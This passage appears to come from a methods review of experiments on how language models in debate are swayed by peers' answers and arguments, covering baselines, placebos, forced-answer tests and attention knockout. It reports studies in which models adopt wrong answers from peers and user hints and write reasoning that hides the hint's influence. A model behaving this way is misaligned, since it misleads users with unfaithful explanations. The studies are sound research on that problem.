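The possible size of the error is easy to estimate. Suppose every rationale revealed its answer as effectively as a bare answer line does. On Qwen, subtracting the answer's 0.59 logits from the rationale's 1.31 leaves 0.72 for the argument, and the reasoning share falls to 0.72/1.31, or 55%. In general, complete leakage reduces a measured share $s$ to

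$$s_{\text{argument}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{reasoning}} - \Delta_{\text{answer}}}{\Delta_{\text{reasoning}}} = 2 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

Gemma's 60% would fall to 33%. Even with complete leakage, the argument would still account for slightly more than half of the influence on Qwen, but the answer would account for most of the influence on Gemma.

The Qwen results don't fit complete leakage very well. The final-answer line added 0.64 logits on top of the reasoning, slightly more than the bare answer added on its own. It should have added little if the reasoning had already revealed the answer.

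Perhaps most of the rationales revealed little, or the format of the final-answer line may have its own effect. Each peer response ended with such a line, and the researchers took their measurement after adding the opening of an identical line to the prompt. A language model could simply complete the new line with a letter that had followed the same opening earlier. The researchers could check this by wording the peer's answer differently, for example as "I would choose the third option".

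Leakage seems more plausible on Gemma's knowledge questions. If a rationale reveals its answer, both partial messages contain that answer, and adding their effects counts it twice. The sum is then too large, and on these questions it was too large by 1.77 logits. Diminishing returns could produce the same excess, for instance if the answer alone already caused most of the shift in the margin. An easy first check for leakage would be to search the edited responses for the peer's letter or the wording of its option.

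### Why the no-peer arm is the wrong baseline

Batra and colleagues subtract the no-peer margin from every arm, so any effect of simply having text in the peer's place remains in all of their results. Call this effect $d$. Let $a$ be the effect of the answer, $b$ the effect of the reasoning, and $c$ the interaction, which is any further effect of having both. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{answer}} = d + a, \qquad \Delta_{\text{reasoning}} = d + b, \qquad \Delta_{\text{full}} = d + a + b + c.$$

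The sum of the two partial effects contains $d$ twice, while the full effect contains it once. The residual is therefore

$$\Delta_{\text{answer}} + \Delta_{\text{reasoning}} - \Delta_{\text{full}} = d - c.$$

A residual near zero means that $d$ and $c$ are about equal. Unless $d$ is also near zero, this does not show that the answer and reasoning are additive.

The share changes as well:

$$s = \frac{b + d}{a + b + 2d}.$$

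If $d$ is positive, adding it to both effects pulls the measured share toward 50%. If $d$ is negative, the measured share moves away from 50%. For the overall Qwen figures, different values of $d$ would imply:

| Assumed $d$ (logits) | Answer, $a$ | Reasoning, $b$ | Corrected reasoning share | Interaction, $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.79 | 1.51 | 66% | −0.15 |
| 0 | 0.59 | 1.31 | 69% | 0.05 |
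| 0.2 | 0.39 | 1.11 | 74% | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 83% | 0.45 |

If $d$ is 0.2, the reasoning share rises from 69% to 74%, and data that looked additive imply an interaction of 0.25 logits. These values of $d$ are hypothetical, but a positive value is plausible because neutral text can weaken a receiver's preference for its earlier answer, as the neutral reminders in Hu and Qu's tests did. This can raise the margin even if the receiver has learned nothing about the peer's answer.

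For Gemma, a $d$ of 0.43 would account for the whole residual without any interaction, and would raise the share only from 60% to about 62%. But Llama's residual is negative, so if $d$ is zero or positive, the answer and reasoning must have reinforced each other by at least 0.69 logits.

The calculation also assumes that $d$ is the same for a short answer line and a long rationale. If only the longer text has an effect, of 0.2 logits, Qwen's corrected share is 65% instead of 74%. The baseline can therefore bias the share in either direction.

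A content-free placebo is a better baseline because it also contains $d$, so subtracting it removes $d$ from the estimate. Ideally, the experimenter would use two versions, one as short as the answer line to compare with the answer-only arm, and one as long as the rationale to compare with the rationale-only and full-message arms. The estimates are then $a$, $b$ and $a + b + c$, and any residual reflects only the interaction. This corrects for the presence of text but not for leakage, which needs a separate test.

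Batra and colleagues used neutral filler of matched length in a separate experiment on the models' internal workings, but they report the results as percentages of the peer's effect, which don't provide a value for $d$. Adding the placebos to the decomposition would take little compute, because each measurement requires the model to process a prompt but not to write a response.

### Other experiments with reasoning but no stated answer

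Two experiments that passed reasoning between models also found large effects after removing the stated answer, though they used different measures. Pal and colleagues tested five models on 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to calculate clinical values from patient notes. With no reasoning text, pairs of models gave the same answer 25% of the time. With shared reasoning text, agreement rose to as much as 66%.

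Some of this agreement was on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, scored 45% with no reasoning text and 24% when given reasoning from a much smaller model. In another test, reinforcement learning on a small model raised the agreement its reasoning produced among other models from 11% to 39%, but those models' average accuracy stayed at about 30%.

Pal and colleagues placed the borrowed reasoning where each receiver's own thinking would normally go, and Cheng and colleagues did much the same. Batra and colleagues' relabelling test suggests that receivers give text more weight when it appears to be their own, so these results may overstate the influence of a peer's rationale in a debate. The comparison with an empty thinking space also has the baseline problem described above, because it doesn't separate the effect of relevant reasoning from the effect of having any reasoning at all.

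Aggarwal and colleagues presented their faulty rationales separately from the receiver's own work, and counted how many correct answers became wrong. Across 28 pairs of models, the average was 49% on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, 40% on a simpler set of word problems, 28% on ARC-Challenge and 30% on a commonsense benchmark. (The published averages are not fully consistent. The results broken down by the model that wrote the rationale imply about 41% on GSM8K.)

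These estimates also don't isolate persuasion. The prompt with a rationale asked for the final answer "using the logic provided", so a receiver that reached a wrong answer may have been following the instruction. The prompt without a rationale contained only the question. The researchers also didn't record which wrong answer each faulty rationale supported, so they could count how many correct answers were lost but not how often receivers adopted the answer a rationale supported. A control with neutral text under the same instruction would have shown how many correct answers receivers lost without a faulty argument.

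## Whether movement depends on what the argument says

A rationale-only arm can show a large effect even if receivers would have moved just as far after reading nonsense. A rationale's length, fluency or resemblance to a solution could move a receiver whether or not the steps make sense. People in the copying-machine study by Langer and colleagues often accepted an empty reason, and the 69% reasoning share that Batra and colleagues found on Qwen doesn't rule out similar behavior in language models.

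An experimenter can test whether movement depends on what the argument says by keeping the peer's answer fixed, replacing the real argument with an empty one, and measuring how much the movement decreases.

### One wrong answer, presented four ways

Hao and colleagues ran this test with a single peer that always supported a wrong answer. Each prompt gave the receiver a question, a correct "previous answer" and one of four messages from the peer, and told it to answer again. In the tank problem, the receiver would start with the correct answer, C (22.5 minutes), and the peer would support B (30 minutes). The messages would look something like this:

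| Type of message | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Stance | "Answer: B." |
| Assertion | "Answer: B. This is the correct answer." |
| Generic text | "Answer: B. This option suits the question as a whole and does not conflict with the information given. It is also more complete than the alternatives." |
| Specific wrong rationale | "Answer: B. The tank holds 240 litres and drains at 8 litres a minute. Dividing 240 by 8 gives 30 minutes." |

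The generic text would fit any option on any question, so it gives no more reason to choose B than the stance does. It has the length and layout of an argument but only states an answer. One published example describes its answer as "a reasonable and appropriate choice" without mentioning the subject of the question. GPT-5.4 wrote the specific rationales, which use the details of the question. One cites the symptoms of a patient with sinusitis as evidence of an immune disorder.

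Three models received the same 500 cases. They adopted the peer's wrong answer at these rates (in %):

| Message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| Assertion | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| Generic text | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| Specific wrong rationale | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

The cases come from only 100 questions, so Hao and colleagues resampled whole questions to calculate the 95% intervals. In percentage points, the differences between neighbouring rows that bear most on the argument were:

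| Difference | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text minus assertion | +13.4 (7.8 to 19.6) | −12.0 (−17.8 to −6.6) | −1.4 (−5.6 to 3.2) |
| Specific rationale minus generic text | +8.8 (2.2 to 15.6) | +25.4 (17.8 to 33.0) | +18.0 (11.2 to 25.2) |

Generic text raised adoption in GPT-4o, lowered it in DeepSeek and did little in Qwen. This pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, because the effect was 25.4 points higher in GPT-4o than in DeepSeek (interval 17.6 to 33.8). DeepSeek may have sensibly treated the lack of a real reason as evidence that the peer had none, but the experiment doesn't test this.

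Specific rationales produced more adoption than generic text in all three models, which is the experiment's main evidence that receivers respond to an argument's content.

The effect of a bare claim of correctness also differed between the models. It made no clear difference to adoption by GPT-4o (+0.4 points, interval −5.8 to 6.4) but raised adoption by Qwen by 14.4 points. For Qwen, this one confident sentence produced nearly half of the 31-point gain between the stance and the specific rationale. An experimenter who compared only those two messages would have attributed the whole gain to the argument.

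### The size of the effect depends on the comparison

The usual baseline for an argument's effect is the bare answer, here the stance. Generic text offers another, and the two give quite different results (in percentage points):

| Specific rationale compared with | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | +22.6 | +17.2 | +31.0 |
| Generic text | +8.8 | +25.4 | +18.0 |

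Measured against the stance, the argument had its smallest effect on DeepSeek. Measured against generic text, it had its largest effect there.

For GPT-4o, generic text is the more informative baseline. It produced 13.8 of the 22.6 points without giving any reason for the answer, so the other 8.8 points depend on the specific argument. For DeepSeek, the same baseline probably exaggerates the argument's effect. Generic text made this model less likely to adopt the peer's answer than a bare stance did, so part of the 25.4 points only offsets the negative effect of an obviously empty argument. Reporting comparisons with both baselines shows whether the placebo has an effect of its own. In this experiment, both comparisons are positive for every model, so the choice of baseline doesn't change the direction of the result.

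### Limits of the four-message experiment

The specific rationales differ from the generic text in length as well as in the reasons they give. The generic text is about 130 tokens longer than an assertion, and a specific rationale is about 100 tokens longer still. Hao and colleagues therefore describe their results as responses to whole messages and do not claim to have isolated the effect of explanation quality.

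The specific and generic texts also seem to differ in whether they repeat the answer. In the published examples, all three specific rationales restate it during the argument, whereas the generic texts refer only to "this answer" or "this option". If repeating a conclusion is persuasive in itself, some of the gain from specific rationales comes from repetition rather than reasoning. Adding the option's wording to the generic text the same number of times would remove this difference.

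The researchers picked questions on which GPT-4o had switched from a right answer to a wrong one after reading its peers' reasoning, which raises GPT-4o's adoption rates. They didn't select questions for the other two models' weaknesses, so comparing GPT-4o's 87.0% with DeepSeek's 37.2% is not a fair test of how easily the two models are persuaded. The selection is unlikely to explain the advantage of specific over generic messages, however, because that advantage was larger in the other two models.

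The "previous answer" is a more serious problem. It was always correct, but GPT-4o had given that answer in only 253 of the 500 cases. In another 193 (39% of all cases), GPT-4o's first answer was the same wrong answer that the peer supported, so a receiver that "adopted" the peer's answer may simply have gone back to its own first choice. This inflates GPT-4o's adoption rates and could also affect the differences between messages, because a receiver that already favours an answer needs less of an argument to choose it. Analysing the 253 genuine cases separately would show how much this matters.

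Hao and colleagues ran two further tests on GPT-4o, with different prompts and materials. One used another 500-case protocol without an assertion message. The other made new calls on the 145 cases, described earlier, in which GPT-4o had once resisted the peer's bare answer. Wrong-answer rates (in %) were:

| Test | Stance | Assertion | Generic text | Specific wrong rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
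| Main experiment, 500 cases | 64.4 | 64.8 | 78.2 | 87.0 |
| Alternative protocol, 500 cases | 63.6 | Not tested | 65.6 | 77.8 |
| New calls on 145 cases | 45.5 | 48.3 | 50.3 | 72.4 |

Adding generic text to the stance increased its effect by 13.8 points in the main experiment, but by only 2.0 and 4.8 points in the other tests. In the 145 cases, generic text had an advantage of 2.1 points over an assertion, with an interval of −4.0 to 8.8. The wording of the generic text also seems to matter. Three versions, tested on separately selected groups of cases, led to wrong answers 20%, 30% and 39% of the time. The main experiment therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o is generally swayed by empty reasoning.

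The advantage of specific rationales over generic text is more consistent. It was 8.8 points in the main experiment, 12.2 in the alternative protocol and 22.1 in the 145 cases (interval 9.4 to 35.7).

### Length, repetition and style

Researchers can test the effect of length by adding meaningless text. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, did this with a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before answering. The model had to defend a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that the receiver had answered correctly. When its message included its thinking as well as the final argument, receivers adopted the wrong answer considerably more often.

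The researchers then replaced the thinking with other text of exactly the same length. Padding and random tokens were almost as persuasive as the real thinking, and repeating the conclusion was more persuasive. In a further test at a fixed length, stating the conclusion once, surrounded by padding, worked about as well as stating it ten times. This strengthens the suspicion that the specific rationales in the four-message experiment were persuasive partly because they restated their answer.

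The content did have some effect, though. When Zhao and colleagues substituted another model's thinking about the same question, the message was less persuasive than one with no thinking. They attribute this to flawed or contradictory reasoning. Another possible explanation is that the substituted thinking included statements that the answer was false, even though the prompt told persuaders to assume it was true. Reading a sample of the substituted texts would help decide between these explanations.

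All of these substitutions used one persuader and one receiver, Qwen2.5-7B, and the receiver could reply only with a single letter. A receiver with no room to work through an argument may rely more on superficial features. Other models reacted differently to extra text. Generic text made DeepSeek less likely to adopt the peer's answer, and an irrelevant sentence made the auditing agents in Wang's experiment move less. Guerra and colleagues found that repeating an unattributed claim had almost no effect. Experimenters therefore need to check each receiver for a preference for long messages and cannot apply a general correction.

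Asking for a longer argument tests the effect of length less cleanly than adding padding does. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had a receiver read the opinions of five peers, one of which defended a wrong answer in anywhere from one sentence to three paragraphs. Longer wrong arguments lowered the receiver's accuracy on most tasks. But three paragraphs can hold more reasons and detail than one sentence, so either the length or the additional argument could explain the result.

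Ko and colleagues also told the adversarial peers to stress their credibility, their logic or an emotional appeal. The effect depended on the model and the task. These styles gave the peers little extra influence over a small Qwen model and sometimes made it more accurate. A larger Qwen model was more vulnerable on academic questions. On a test of social bias, its reaction depended on whether the question contained enough information to determine the answer.

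In the same experiments, arguments for wrong answers usually did more damage when they came from more capable models. Those models may have argued better, but they could also have chosen more tempting wrong answers, because the adversaries' instructions seem to have left that choice to them. Testing the effect of the argument alone would require every model to defend the same wrong answer.

### Forced opposition on matters of opinion

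The experiments so far mostly use questions with a right answer, so a receiver can reject an argument because it already has that answer. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, studied survey questions on political and social issues, which have no right answer. Three models from different developers (GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling) debated 50 of these questions in pairs.

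In a supplementary experiment, Qian went back to selected points in the debates and intervened. A private instruction told the model whose turn it was to oppose the main conclusion of the message it was answering and to give concrete reasons. The other model, the receiver, then replied without seeing the instruction. Across 300 such cases, receivers responded as follows (in %):

| Receiver's response | Original debate | Forced opposition |
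|---|---|---|
| Reported qualified disagreement with the peer | 25.7 | 76.0 |
| Changed its chosen option | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| Changed its main conclusion, as judged by another model | 5.0 | 6.7 |

Receivers argued back much more often, but almost none of the additional disagreement led to a different answer.

To catch smaller movements, Qian also measured how strongly the two open-weight models, Qwen and Inkling, endorsed their own earlier statements. Each model read its statement again and rated it on a seven-point scale from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". Instead of taking only the most likely rating, Qian averaged all seven, weighted by the probability $p(k)$ that the model gave each one:

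$$\mu = \sum_{k=1}^{7} k\,p(k).$$

The model did this once after the peer's argument and once after neutral filler of about the same length, which repeated a sentence about a moderator noting the time. The average ratings were:

| Receiver | Debate | After filler | After the peer's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Original | 6.76 | 6.26 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Forced opposition | 6.76 | 5.54 |
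| Inkling | Original | 6.99 | 6.89 |
| Inkling | Forced opposition | 6.99 | 6.79 |

When peers had to oppose the receiver, Inkling's endorsement barely changed, but Qwen's fell by about 1.2 points. That was more than twice its fall in the original debates, where about half of the peers' messages strongly agreed with the receiver.

The argument's length can't explain why Qwen lowered its rating, because the filler was about as long. But the filler, like the "N/A" placeholder in the handoff experiment, omitted both the peer's position and its reasons. Qwen might have lowered its rating just as much after reading only "I disagree with your conclusion." Testing that message with and without padding would show how much the reasons contributed.

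Endorsement could fall while the chosen options stayed stable because the models rated a whole paragraph of conclusions and reasons, so a model could give up one of its reasons and keep its answer. In one ordinary debate, about whether a university education matters more for boys than for girls, Inkling conceded that it had been wrong to call university a fundamental right but still completely disagreed with the statement.

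The low rate of change also doesn't show that arguments can't change these models' answers. The debate prompt included an instruction not to change position merely because they had to report it, which probably reduced the drift common in other experiments. The forced arguments may also have been poor, since many of the challengers had to attack a conclusion they had just agreed with. Without a measure of argument quality, a low rate of change could mean either that the receivers resist good arguments or that they rightly reject poor ones.

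### Correct against incorrect arguments

The four-message experiment shows that plausible reasons move receivers more than empty text does. It does not show whether sound reasons move them more than unsound ones, because every argument in it supported a wrong answer. Testing that requires correct and incorrect arguments of equal length and fluency.

Agarwal and Khanna (2025) came close to this comparison in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*. One agent explained the correct answer to a question about a common misconception, and another defended a false one. Both had the same word limit, which ranged from 30 to 300 words. A judge running on the same model then chose between them. Even small models could write false arguments that won, and the judge often expressed high confidence in its choice. For most models, confident mistakes were least common at around 100 words.

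However, the agents also had different style instructions. The one with the correct answer had to be neutral and factual, while the one with the false answer had to be forceful and emotional and admit no doubt. A judge that chose the false answer could have been responding to the tone or to the argument. The judge also had no earlier answer of its own, so Agarwal and Khanna measured a choice between two messages, not whether a receiver that has already answered adopts a different answer.

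The ordinary debates that Hao and colleagues recorded allow a rougher comparison, between receivers that started out right and moved to a peer's wrong answer, and receivers that started out wrong and moved to a peer's right one. All of these receivers had kept their answer in the no-peer arm, and each of those that started out wrong had at least one peer with the right answer. Hao and colleagues adjusted the rates so that both groups had the same amount of support from peers for their first answers. The adjusted adoption rates (in %) were:

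| Change | Answer-only | Full message | Added by reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| From right to wrong | 24.4 | 32.1 | +7.7 |
| From wrong to right | 33.1 | 40.4 | +7.3 |

When receivers saw only their peers' answers, they were already more likely to move to a right answer than to a wrong one. Adding the reasoning increased both kinds of change by almost the same amount, so these results show no sign that reading the arguments made GPT-4o better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

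This comparison also has weaknesses, since the two groups contain different receivers and the arguments were not matched for length or fluency. The effect of reasoning varied with peer support, which the averages don't show. Among receivers that no peer agreed with, reasoning raised the rate of changes from right to wrong by 27.5 points and from wrong to right by 15.7. Among those with one supporter, the increases were 19.7 and 25.2 points.

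An experiment designed for the purpose would give the same receivers a right and a wrong argument on each question, in separate calls, and use an answer-only message to measure the pull of each answer by itself. If $A$ is the adoption rate, the advantage of correct arguments is

$$\left(A^{\text{right}}_{\text{full}} - A^{\text{right}}_{\text{answer}}\right) - \left(A^{\text{wrong}}_{\text{full}} - A^{\text{wrong}}_{\text{answer}}\right).$$

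For the debates in the table, this comes to −0.4 points. Receivers would need to begin with a third answer, so that either message could change their answer. Subtracting the answer-only rates matters because a receiver may switch to the right answer as soon as it sees it, even without an argument, and the switch would then be wrongly credited to the argument.

A more direct test is to keep the answer fixed and make the argument invalid. In the tank problem, the sound rationale for C begins "The tank has to lose three quarters of its 240 litres". Changing "lose" to "keep" invalidates the argument without affecting its length, fluency or conclusion. If receivers adopt C less often after the change, they are responding to the logic. If they adopt it equally often, they may have missed the mistake or silently corrected it. Asking them afterwards whether each step is right would help distinguish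 these possibilities.

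## Whether the answer changes before the receiving agent reasons

Suppose the receiver in the tank problem switches from B to C and writes, "My peer's point that only three quarters of the water has to drain convinced me." This explanation doesn't prove that the argument persuaded the receiver. A receiver that switched only because a peer chose C would still have to justify its new answer, and it could take that justification from the peer's message.

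### What the receiver's explanation can hide

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, compared models' reasoning with and without a hint in the prompt. The hint came from the user or "a Stanford professor" and favoured one option without giving reasons, much like an answer-only message. On questions with a right answer, the hinted option was always wrong.

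When three open-weight models chose the hinted option, their reasoning most often supported another answer, or none, and then switched abruptly at the end. Sometimes it reached the hinted option through a calculation error or an invented fact. On matters of opinion, it usually gave only the advantages of the hinted side. The length, grammar and tone of the reasoning hardly changed, so a reader could not spot the hint's influence from the style.

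The explanations were just as uninformative when a model resisted the hint. If a model followed the hint when answering directly but not when reasoning first, its reasoning usually didn't mention the hint.

Instructions also affect what a receiver writes about its peers. In Qian's debates on opinion questions, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement with the peer under friendly instructions, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet the models switched options in only 4% to 5% of turns in two-member debates. After a peer had mildly disagreed with them, though, models that reported strong agreement with the peer switched options in 55% to 100% of cases, depending on which models were debating. Each model wrote its report and its new choice in the same response, so the report can't show what caused the choice.

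Some evidence suggests that a model's reasoning and final answer usually match. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text for sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's view. The rate of giving in differed between the reasoning and the final answer by an average of only 1.39 percentage points in single exchanges and 0.77 in longer ones. However, the two would match whether the reasoning produced the answer or the model chose the answer first and wrote the reasoning to fit it.

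If arguments spread through a debate, agents that agree afterwards should also reason more alike. Wang and Yang (2026) tested this in *The Consistency Illusion* with three agents answering medical questions. They split each response into steps and scored how similar the steps were between agents that chose the same answer. After one round of debate, similarity fell slightly, from 0.801 to 0.787 on one benchmark and from 0.801 to 0.769 on the other. In a sample from the second benchmark, 5% of the agents that supported the majority answer after debate gave no identifiable reasoning steps.

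The share of matched steps that contradicted each other also fell, from 10.4% to 3.5% and from 14.4% to 5.4%. This result is less secure, because about 15% of questions had no majority answer after debate and were excluded from the comparison. When Wang and Yang assigned those questions the highest possible contradiction rate, debate had a higher rate than independent voting. They also assigned the missing questions a very low overall alignment score, but this check could only strengthen their finding that debate lowers alignment.

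The scores also include agents that never changed their answer. A more direct test of persuasion would compare each receiving agent that adopted a peer's answer with that peer.

### The forced-answer test

Another approach is to find out what the receiver would have answered before it wrote its explanation. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) credits earlier use of this method to Lanham and colleagues (2023), who tested whether models rely on their written reasoning. Batra and colleagues applied it to debate as follows:

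1. Take a response in which the receiver changed its answer, and cut its reasoning after 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its length.
2. Return the prompt and the remaining reasoning to the model, and add the start of a final-answer line, as when measuring the adoption margin.
3. Take the most probable letter and compare it with the answer the receiver originally went on to write.

At 0%, the model has read its peers' messages but written nothing. They ran the same test on answers that changed in the reflection arm, where the receiver had read no peers. The share of forced answers that matched the final answer (in %) was:

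| Reasoning kept | Arm | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Debate | 65.4 | 52.4 | 48.5 |
| None | Reflection | 22.3 | 35.4 | 12.6 |
| All | Debate | 94.1 | 86.8 | 97.0 |
| All | Reflection | 88.8 | 92.4 | 98.1 |

About half to two thirds of the changes in debate were therefore predictable before the receiver wrote any reasoning. Debate and reflection still differed when compared on the same questions, by 40.9 points for Qwen, 15.6 for Llama and 35.9 for Gemma. Receivers that kept their answer also gave it 97% to 99% of the time when forced to answer immediately, so the test doesn't make models switch at random.

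Copying may explain part of the difference, as suggested earlier for the adoption margin. A model that repeats a letter from an earlier final-answer line can match the new answer in debate, because a peer has usually given that answer. It can hardly ever do so in reflection, because the prompt contains only the receiver's own earlier response.

The test also leaves just over half of the changes in debate on Gemma unexplained, because they did not yet show in the forced answer at 0%. Those receivers may have settled on the new answer while writing, or they may have changed by chance, since the researchers sampled the original responses at a temperature of 1.

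### Placebos in place of the receiver's own reasoning

A receiver that has to answer at once also has less text between the peers' messages and its answer than it normally would. To check whether this matters, Batra and colleagues put two kinds of placebo where Qwen's own reasoning would go. One was neutral filler of matched length, which repeated "Let me work through this carefully." The other was reasoning that the same model had written about a different question of the same type. The share of forced answers that matched the final answer (in %) was:

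| Text before the forced answer | Debate | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 22.3 |
| Neutral filler | 62.9 | 15.6 |
| Reasoning about another question | 52.6 | 48.0 |

With filler text that had no content, the debate rate fell by only 2.5 points (95% interval from a fall of 5.4 to a rise of 0.4), and the gap between the arms grew slightly. The early answer therefore persists despite the added text.

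Reasoning about another question cut the gap between the debate and reflection arms from 43.0 to 4.6 points. Only a third of the narrowing came from the debate arm, where the rate fell by about 13 points. The other two thirds came from the reflection arm, where the rate rose by about 26 points although there was no peer influence to remove. The narrowing therefore doesn't show that the early change was an illusion or that unrelated reasoning wipes out the peers' influence.

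Unrelated reasoning may simply disrupt the answer. Judging by the published question counts and examples, about four fifths of the benchmark's questions with listed options have only two. On those questions, a receiver that changed its answer must have switched to the other option. A random forced answer would therefore match the new answer half the time, and the match rates in both arms were close to 50%.

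The inserted reasoning could also have favoured a particular answer, which would make it a poor placebo. Many questions of the same type share the same options, such as "comply" and "refuse" for harmful requests, and reasons for refusing one request often apply to another.

Giving the same unrelated reasoning to receivers that kept their answer would help show whether it is disruptive. If it is, their 97% to 99% match should fall sharply. Taking the reasoning from a different type of question, and removing any mention of options, would show how much of the result comes from shared content. Until these tests are run, the filler result is good evidence that the early answer doesn't depend on the amount of text, but we can infer little from the result with unrelated reasoning about when the peers had their effect.

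### Blocking access to the peer's message

Attention knockout tests how a peer's message affects the answer inside the model. In most language models, a mechanism called attention gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much it contributes to processing the current token. The experimenter sets the weights on the peer's message to zero for all later tokens. The message stays in the prompt, but attention can't pass its information to those tokens.

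Batra and colleagues measured how far this lowered the adoption margin $m$, and used neutral filler in the peer's place as the zero point:

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{m(\text{message}) - m(\text{blocked})}{m(\text{message}) - m(\text{filler})}.$$

A share of 100% means blocking the message lowers the margin as much as replacing it with filler. The share was 80% on Qwen (95% interval 75% to 84%), 132% on Llama (122% to 144%) and 117% on Gemma (111% to 123%).

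Qwen's result is below 100% probably because only 8 of its 32 layers use ordinary attention. The others carry information forward in a running state that this method can't block.

The share exceeds 100% when the margin is lower with the message blocked than with filler. For example, if the margin is +1.0 with the real message, −1.0 with filler and −1.4 with the message blocked, the share is 2.4/2.0, or 120%.

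One possible reason, as with the no-peer baseline earlier, is that filler itself raises the margin. If blocking the peer's message worked like deleting it, filler would account for about 24% of the total shift on Llama and 15% on Gemma. Blocking could also push the margin below its normal no-peer level. Attention weights always add up to one, so blocking the message increases the weight on everything else, including the receiver's own earlier response.

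The second explanation has some support. When the researchers blocked part of the receiver's own earlier response instead, the measured effect of the peer rose by 14% on Qwen and 20% on Gemma, which suggests that the two texts compete. Measuring the margin with no peer text would help distinguish the explanations. Batra and colleagues read any share above 100% as "all of the effect".

They also found that the peer's message influences the answer mostly through the tokens between the message and the final position, where the model chooses its letter. These tokens include the receiver's own earlier response. Preventing only the final position from drawing on the message removed about 20% to 30% of the effect. The model has therefore already combined the message with other parts of the prompt before it writes anything.

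### Early commitment and persuasion

An early change is compatible with persuasion, because a model processes the whole prompt before it produces its first token. In the tank problem, it can use the point about three quarters of the water as it reads the prompt, and favour C from the start. The effect of the peer's reasoning in the rationale-only arm was also measured before the receiving agent reasoned, although answer leakage may account for some of it.

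An early change is evidence that the receiver's new answer did not come from its own written reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for an answer that a model has settled on before it reasons. A good argument, a bad argument or a bare answer can each lead a receiver to one. To separate these causes, an experimenter could run the forced-answer test in each control arm. If bare answers produce nearly as many early changes as full messages, exposure to the peer's answer is enough to explain most of them. If early changes become rarer when the peer's argument contains an invalid step, the receiver must be responding to the argument's content.

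Reasoning can still affect the receiver's answer even when the receiver has an early preference. Among the cases that Feng and colleagues classified, Qwen2.5-7B followed a user's wrong hint 423 times when it answered directly. In 332 of those cases, it returned to its original answer when it reasoned first. Claude-3.5-Sonnet followed the hint more often after reasoning, 272 times compared with 162 when it answered directly.

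They also read the internal preferences of the three open-weight models at ten points during the reasoning, and concluded that sycophancy develops as a model reasons rather than being fixed at the start. Some of the shift in preferences follows from how they grouped the cases. For example, cases where the model follows the hint only after reasoning will almost inevitably begin near the original answer and move toward the hinted one.

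Such reversals look rarer in debate, where nearly all receivers that kept their answer also gave it when forced to answer immediately. But on public-policy questions and moral trade-offs, Batra and colleagues found that Qwen's forced answers changed 15 to 20 points more often than its written ones, so some early changes did not appear in the written answers.

A receiver can also change its answer while still representing the information behind its old one. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models to complete statements such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is...". To answer, a model must identify the country as Spain, which nobody mentions. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, without reasons.

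At the point where the receiver began its new answer, the researchers converted the model's internal state into a ranking of words. They checked whether the original intermediate fact was in the top 100, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated one. Among receivers that gave in to their peers, the difference was 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, 22 for Qwen3.6-27B, 24 for Gemma-4-E4B and only 3 for Llama-3.1-8B. When the prompt hid the receiver's earlier answer, it was between 25 and 43 points for all four models. (Hiding that answer also raised the share of Qwen3.5-4B receivers that gave in from 8% to 89%, another reason to keep it the same in every arm.)

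Ni and Zou call these receivers silent dissenters, but they note that the model represents a premise and not necessarily a belief. The model could infer "Spain" just from rereading the question, whatever it now takes the answer to be. It would be useful to repeat the measurement with receivers that had adopted a correct answer after reading a sound argument. If the premise behind their old, wrong answer were just as detectable, finding it would not be evidence that a receiver had gone along with its peers without being persuaded.

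## A complete experiment, from arms to estimates

Suppose an experimenter wants to know how often one model's argument changes another model's answer. The experiment below combines the main arms, with one receiver and one peer on each of 400 multiple-choice questions. The results are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, but the mistakes to avoid come from real experiments.

### Saving the first answers and building the arms

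Both models first answer a large pool of questions without communicating, and the program saves every response in full. It puts each question's options in a random order before this step and keeps that order in every later prompt. If the receiver tends to prefer option A, that preference will then favour the peer's answer on some questions and the receiver's own answer on others. (Reordering the options later would not work, because the saved reasoning already refers to them by letter.)

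The experimenter then picks 400 questions on which the two models disagree. This choice should depend only on the models' first answers. Hao and colleagues, by contrast, chose 145 cases because GPT-4o had resisted a peer's bare answer, which fixed the rate of wrong answers for the bare answer at zero. As a result, generic text seemed to add 29.7 points to the rate of wrong answers in the calls used for the selection. In the new calls described earlier, it added only 4.8 points.

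For each question, the program builds five prompts, one for each arm: no-peer, content-free placebo, answer-only, rationale-only and full-message. Every prompt contains the question, the receiver's saved response and the same request to reconsider. The program copies the peer's text from the peer's saved response and never asks the peer to write it again. Each prompt goes to the receiver in a separate call, so the same receiver can take part in all five arms.

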